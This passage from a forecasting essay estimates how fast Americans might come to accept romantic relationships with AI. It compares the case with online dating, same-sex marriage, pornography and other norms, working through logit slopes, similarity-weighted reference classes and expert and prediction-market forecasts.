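| Online dating | Users seemed desperate | Yes | Yes | Leads to them | Dating companies, and users, who have more people to choose from | Majority approval within 18 years of Match.com's launch |
| Video calling | Being seen | Yes | Yes | Keeps couples in touch | Phone and software companies, and anyone with a camera | About 50 years to general use, with little stigma |
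| Love for a celebrity | Fans seemed foolish or immature | Yes, but one who does not know the fan | Yes | May replace them | Media companies and performers | No clear change in seventy years |
| Love for a fictional character | Fans seemed deluded or antisocial | No | Yes | May replace them | Makers of games and merchandise | Little sign of change in 15 years |
| Interracial marriage | Marrying outside one's race | Yes | No | Creates them | The couples and their families | Majority approval 39 years after the first poll |
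| Same-sex marriage | Breaking religious and moral rules | Yes | Partly | Creates them | The couples and their families | From 27% to 71% in 26 years, then down to 65% |
| IVF | It seemed unnatural | Yes, the child | Yes | Gives couples children | Infertile couples and clinics | Majority support within weeks of the first birth |
| Pornography | Indecency, and harm to users and performers | Only on a screen | Yes | May replace them | Producers and websites | 30% in 2011, 43% in 2018, 31% in 2026 |
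| Affairs | Betrayal | Yes | Yes | Threatens them | No company or campaign | None |
| AI relationships | Users seem lonely or deluded, and many people distrust AI | No | Yes | Critics say it replaces them | AI companies | Not yet measured |

### The differences that matter most

How easily people can hide a practice is a poor predictor of whether the public will come to accept it. People can hide online dating, pornography, an affair or a crush on a singer, and public opinion of these ranges from majority approval to almost none. A practice that is easy to hide can spread before the public approves of it. But when people hide it, their friends and relatives seldom see an ordinary person doing it, so they have little reason to change their opinion.

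A better guide is whether the practice leads to something that outsiders already value. Online dating produced couples and IVF produced babies, and both won majority approval within twenty years of launch. Love for a celebrity or a fictional character produces nothing that outsiders would recognise as a success. This pattern deserves only moderate confidence because it comes from a handful of cases and was spotted after their outcomes were known. It suggests that AI relationships could move toward the online dating row if AI partners helped shy people find human ones and their friends could see it happening.

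Having a human partner also seems important for acceptance, but it is clearly not enough, since most Americans still condemn affairs and polygamy. Sex toys come closest to an exception. They don't require a human partner, and according to Dehnert and Van Ouytsel, most people now accept them. But people don't present sex toys as partners. Accepting a device is probably a different judgment from accepting a relationship with it, and the forecast concerns the relationship.

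Reference classes differ in who gains when a practice spreads, and this gets less attention than it deserves. Every new member of a dating site made it slightly more useful to the others, and the parents of a gay son had a reason to want gay relationships to be accepted. A person with an AI partner gains very little when a stranger gets one too, apart from some relief at no longer being unusual. Some people may feel that they lose. A single woman who wants a husband, or a father who hopes for grandchildren, has a reason to object to AI relationships that didn't apply to online dating. AI companies gain as these relationships spread and can pay for advertising, but the public may well discount what they say.

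### For and against each class

Online dating appears to fit best. It was a new technology, people could use it in private, and critics called its users desperate, much as they now call people with AI partners lonely. Repeated polls also tracked attitudes toward it. But the stigma faded as more people came to know a couple who had met online, and AI relationships have no equivalent. Being a well-known success is also a poor reason to choose online dating as a reference class.

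Love for fictional characters is the closest match to AI relationships, because there is no human partner and people disapprove of the relationship itself. But there are no repeated polls on it, the best-known case is one man in Tokyo, and a character that could say a few stock phrases is very different from a current chatbot. Love for celebrities has a longer history, but it also lacks repeated polls and is a weaker match because a celebrity is a person.

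Unlike those cases, the marriage norms have decades of survey answers to the same question about other people's relationships. They show how fast opinion can move once it starts, but they are a poor guide to whether it will start, because two people were asking for recognition and their families often came to support them. IVF resembles AI relationships in that opponents called it unnatural, but the public could see a baby born through IVF within a few weeks of the polling that is usually quoted.

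Pornography is the comparison that optimists about AI relationships leave out. It is private and commercial, and critics say it draws people away from human partners. Americans spent at least as much on online pornography as on dating sites in 2004, yet only 31% call pornography morally acceptable today. This is good evidence that something can be widely used for decades while acceptance stays low. But many objections to pornography concern its performers, and a chatbot has none. People with AI partners also usually describe a bond rather than entertainment.

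Affairs are a relevant reference class only for users who already have a human partner. Even for them the match is uncertain, because fewer than a third of the young adults in *Secret Soulmates* rejected a married person's use of a romantic AI. Video calling is useful here only for judging how quickly people take up a technology once they have the equipment.

### How to combine analogies

Two people who each defend a favourite reference class will not settle the matter by arguing. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting methods, calls this "reference class tennis". The essay describes a disagreement between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how to forecast cases with no close precedent. Yudkowsky would think through the causes and draw only loose conclusions. Hanson would rely on categories that have already proved useful elsewhere,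 because inventing a new theory about something unfamiliar is too easy. The essay recommends using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and only then adjusting for details of the case.

Some experimental evidence supports using analogies systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list past cases similar to a conflict, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derived the forecast from those answers. Across eight conflicts, unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 46% for structured analogies. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working in groups did not improve accuracy.

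Forecasts that are 46% accurate are still wrong more often than right, and the conflicts had a short list of possible outcomes, whereas public opinion can settle at any level. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a related study of conflict forecasts, experts were right in 28% of their 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41% of their 35 low-confidence ones. Feeling certain that AI relationships are "just like" online dating is therefore little evidence that they are.

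The procedure does not protect against a biased choice of cases either. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the global warming alarm movement. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". Describing the target as an alarm invites comparison with false alarms. Similarly, a forecaster who describes AI relationships as "a new way to find love" is already leaning toward online dating as the comparison before listing any cases.

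Forecasters can also use a larger class and weight each case by its similarity to the one they are predicting. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this on film revenues and found that it beat standard regression models. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo explains that people saw a film's poster and a line or two about its story, then rated how similar it was to 40 other films. Adding those ratings to the usual predictors, such as budget, brought the average error down to 25%. The head of a film studio told Lovallo that the studio's own forecasts were typically off by 100%, and that it used one comparable film, or at most two. The 100% figure was a remark in a meeting, so the size of the improvement over the studio's forecasts is uncertain.

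In the same researchers' other test, private equity investors expected a median return of about 50% on a current project, according to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*. They then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that this was more than double the return on the closest ones.

These results seem to conflict with the test of consumer electronics by Goodwin and colleagues, in which the most similar product was hardly a better guide than a random one. The number of cases probably explains the difference. Lovallo's method spread its weights over 40 films, while a forecast based on a single best match is affected by all of that match's peculiarities. Far fewer than 40 polled norms resemble AI relationships, so similarity weights can adjust a forecast here but should not dominate it.

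Lovallo's most practical advice is for a team to agree on its reference cases before anyone sees the resulting forecast. Otherwise, people who dislike the forecast will change the list.

### A worked forecast of acceptance

The quantity to forecast is the share of American adults who say an AI relationship is all right for someone else. Logit slopes, which measure the yearly change in log-odds, put the polled cases on a common scale. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose from log-odds of −0.995 in 1996 to 0.895 in 2022, or 0.073 a year. The table gives two slopes for each opinion, one up to a high point and one up to the latest reading. The polygamy row starts in 2011, when Gallup changed its definition.

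| Opinion | Rise | Slope during the rise | Latest reading | Slope to the latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of interracial marriage | 4% (1958) to 94% (2021) | 0.094 | 94% (2021) | 0.094 |
| Online dating is a good way to meet people | 44% (2005) to 59% (2013) | 0.076 | 62% (2015) | 0.073 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 27% (1996) to 71% (2022) | 0.073 | 65% (2026) | 0.054 |
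| Polygamy is morally acceptable | 11% (2011) to 23% (2022) | 0.080 | 19% (2026) | 0.043 |
| Cloning humans is morally acceptable | 7% (2001) to 15% (2015) | 0.061 | 9% (2026) | 0.011 |
| Pornography is morally acceptable | 30% (2011) to 43% (2018) | 0.081 | 31% (2026) | 0.003 |
| Affairs are morally acceptable | 7% (2001) to 8% (2015) | 0.010 | 7% (2026) | 0.000 |

The six opinions that rose did so at surprisingly similar speeds, between 0.06 and 0.09 a year. Choosing the high point with hindsight inflates some of these figures, but their similarity suggests that the speed of a rise is easier to forecast than whether it will last. Four of the six have since fallen back, partly or almost entirely, and the other two are the only ones without a reading after 2021.

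Extrapolating a trend can go badly wrong, as it does for pornography. In 2018 a forecaster could have measured a slope of 0.081, slightly steeper than online dating's, and projected that 59% of Americans would accept pornography by 2026, but Gallup found that 31% did.

The average slope in the last column is 0.040, about half as steep as for the famous successes. That roughly doubles the time AI relationships would need to win majority acceptance. No pollster has measured current acceptance, so the table shows several starting levels. It also includes a slope of 0.026, calculated by weighting the cases by similarity.

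| Share who accept AI relationships now | Years to 50% at 0.075 | Years to 50% at 0.040 | Years to 50% at 0.026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 55 | 85 |
| 20% | 18 | 35 | 53 |
| 30% | 11 | 21 | 33 |
| 40% | 5 | 10 | 16 |

Each case's similarity weight is the number of features it shares with AI relationships out of four: no human on the other side, easy to hide, seen as a rival to human partners, and profitable for companies. Pornography scores 3 if a performer on a screen counts as a human on the other side, online dating and affairs score 2, and same-sex marriage scores 1 because many couples once hid. The others score 0. The weighted average slope is (3 × 0.003 + 2 × 0.073 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.054) / 8, or 0.026. Leaving out affairs, which makes sense for single users, raises it to 0.035. These scores are crude, and another forecaster could defend different ones, but almost any honest scoring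 gives pornography a good deal of weight, which slows the forecast rise in acceptance. Love for fictional characters would score 4 and probably slow it further, but there are no polls to include.

The seven series also give a rough probability. Suppose there is a one in two chance that acceptance now stands at about 30%, and a one in four chance each that it is nearer 20% or 40%. The nearest figure, the 37% of partnered young adults who accepted a married person's use of a romantic AI, probably overstates acceptance among all adults. To pass 50% by the end of 2040, acceptance would need a slope of 0.099 from 20%, 0.061 from 30% or 0.029 from 40%. No series in the table managed 0.099, two managed 0.061 and four managed 0.029. The chance of a majority by 2040 is then

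¼ × 0 + ½ × 2/7 + ¼ × 4/7 = 29%

The same calculation for 2050 gives 50%.

Both numbers are probably too high, because interracial marriage, same-sex marriage and online dating are on the list because they succeeded. Gallup's 2003 list of moral questions is a fairer sample, and only one in eight of its unpopular practices has since won clear majority acceptance. That rate may be too pessimistic for AI relationships, since the sample includes affairs, polygamy and human cloning, which all started at around 7% acceptance. The midpoint between the two methods is about a 20% chance of majority acceptance by 2040 and about 30% by 2050.

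These numbers are only for AI relationships in the strict sense. Using a chatbot for advice or comfort would probably become accepted sooner, as mild attachment to media figures did.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

Experts have also made forecasts about AI companions, mostly about their use, that can't be scored yet. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts by 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations of the share of American adults who would say they used AI for companionship at least once a day. Companionship was defined broadly to include emotional support and social interaction. The panel started from a July 2025 poll that put the share at 6%.

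| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8–15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11–25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16–40% |

The median member of the public expected 20% by 2040. Most of this group had taken part in the same institute's earlier forecasting studies, so they were more practised than a typical survey sample. A tenth of the experts expected more than 60% by 2040.

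The 6% starting point is doubtful. Seven months later, Pew found that only 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship at any frequency, while 10% used them for emotional support or advice. Whether the panel's 10% forecast for 2027 comes true may depend mainly on which pollster asks and how they word the question.

The panelists' written reasons show them choosing different reference classes to support different forecasts. One thought Facebook was the best analogy and pointed out that about half of American adults used it daily in 2021. Another said that about a quarter of adults go to therapy and expected AI companionship to level off at a similar share. Murphy and colleagues think the therapy figure may come from a survey that also counted people who only took medication. Each of these panelists relied on a single example. Using Facebook alone also leaves out products that failed, and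 joining Facebook carried little stigma.

Others argued from causes. Panelists with high forecasts cited loneliness, better technology and AI built into everyday devices. One, who had AI in the car, the kitchen and a pair of glasses, missed it when it was unavailable despite not using it for company. Panelists with low forecasts thought people would prefer other people, and one suggested that most might see reliance on a machine as a kind of failure. Several thought social resistance could last and bring regulation, and one thought suicides possibly caused by AI companions might reduce trust. Some expected stigma to decline as companions became part of familiar platforms, while another expected it to hold back use in conservative settings. Neither side seems to have offered a past rate of change.

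The experts' median forecast rises by about 0.12 log-odds a year from 2025 to 2040. Online dating use rose about twice as fast between 2008 and 2015, so the forecast is not extreme by that standard, but getting people to use something daily is much harder than getting them to try it once.

The experts may be too cautious about the technology. Murphy and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey by the same institute, both experts and forecasters with strong track records significantly underestimated how far AI would advance by 2025. The panel has begun to revisit old questions, but the first one it repeated was about AI's overall impact on society, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The published medians for companionship therefore date from 2025.

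Metaculus has an open question closer to romance, on when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI. In late November 2025, the page for MaxR's older question showed a median of October 2032 from 92 forecasters, with a range from February 2029 to May 2038.

The history of online dating allows a check on that date. If people's acquaintances are roughly a random sample of the population, the logarithm of the share who know *no* user falls in proportion to use. The use needed for half the public to know somebody is then

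current use × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − share who know a user)

In 2013, 11% of adults had dated online and 42% knew someone who had, so 14% would have had to date online for half of adults to know someone who had. The 2015 figures, 15% and 41%, put that threshold at 20%. If AI relationships were as visible as online dating, 14% to 20% of adults would have to have had one for half of adults to know someone who had.

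In Elon University's May 2026 survey, about 2.4% of adult internet users reported romantic chat with an AI. If the ratio of people who know a user to users is the same as it was for online dating in 2013, about 11% of adults should already know someone who has done this. Going from 2.4% to 14% by October 2032 would take a logit slope of about 0.30 a year, faster than online dating's 0.25 in the years when phone apps arrived. It would also require AI relationships to be as visible as online dating, but many people who have them tell almost nobody.

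The median therefore looks early for AI relationships in the strict sense. It is more plausible if "dated" covers any romantic feeling or flirtation, since 6% of adults in Verasight's 2025 survey had felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. The expert panel's forecasts suggest a later date. In Elon's survey, romantic chat was a little under half as common as turning to a chatbot when lonely. If that ratio held, and 30% of adults used AI for companionship daily in 2040, about 14% would use it for romance, just enough for half the country to know someone who does. More people will have tried it than do it daily, so the date could come some years before 2040.

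In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and the play-money prediction site Manifold, also listed a 68% chance that an AI companion app will reach 500 million users by the early 2030s and a 36% chance that some country will legalise marriage to an AI or robot by about 2040. The marriage forecast is less bold than the record of such predictions makes it seem, because only one of nearly 200 countries has to legalise such marriages, and a government might do so for publicity. For the same reason, it provides almost no evidence about acceptance in the United States.

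### Reasons to depart from the record

The main reason to expect faster change is that AI companions have reached young people so quickly. Online dating took 24 years to reach 30% of American adults. *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (The Star, Malaysia, 2025) reports a survey showing that nearly three in four American teenagers had used AI companions by July 2025, and more than half used them regularly. The survey counted any chatbot designed for personal conversation, so much of the use it recorded was curiosity or play. Still, no earlier technology in the comparison reached so many young people so early.

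AI is also improving much faster than dating sites or videophones did, which could raise or lower acceptance. A companion that remembers a user's life and talks fluently removes the objection that people are in love with something that cannot answer, but not the objection that no person chose them. It may even reduce acceptance, because a very good chatbot, unlike a clumsy one, might rival a spouse. Better technology is therefore a strong reason to raise a forecast of use but only a weak reason to raise a forecast of acceptance.

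Publicised deaths, lawsuits and new laws are weaker reasons to expect slower change than people usually assume, because the older cases also had setbacks. The average slope of 0.040 already includes a national campaign against diversity programmes and the collapse in approval of pornography, so subtracting more for bad publicity would partly count it twice. Only a disaster worse than anything in those histories, or a ban on adult use, would justify a large reduction.

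Young adults' doubts are a better reason for caution, because they set AI relationships apart from the cases that gained acceptance. In 1991, young Americans approved of interracial marriage far more than older ones did, so approval was bound to rise as younger generations replaced older ones. Adults under 30 are now the age group most likely to say that chatbots do lonely people more harm than good. If that lasts, acceptance can grow only if people change their minds.

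Americans are also pessimistic about AI's effect on relationships in general. Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more of them expect AI to weaken people's ability to form meaningful relationships than to improve it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that only 7% of American adults expect AI to have a positive effect on personal relationships over the next 20 years. Among AI experts, 22% expected a positive effect on relationships, while 73% expected one on how people do their jobs. No surviving poll shows that online dating had to overcome a similar general belief that the internet was bad for love.

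Under Kahneman and Tversky's rule, a forecaster who finds one side of this argument convincing should move only part of the way toward it. Nobody has measured the correlation the rule requires for intimate technologies, but the results on consumer electronics suggest that it is low. With a correlation of 0.3, an optimist who expects acceptance to grow as fast as it did for interracial marriage would forecast a slope of 0.040 + 0.3 × (0.094 − 0.040), or 0.056. If acceptance starts at 30%, it would reach a majority in about 2042. A pessimist who expects no change at all would forecast a slope of 0.028, which gives a majority in about 2057.

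The current level of acceptance is unknown, and it affects the forecast more than the choice of precedent does. At the average slope, majority acceptance is 10 years away if 40% of adults accept AI relationships now, and 35 years away if 20% do. A single well-worded poll would therefore narrow the forecast more than further debate about which precedent fits best.
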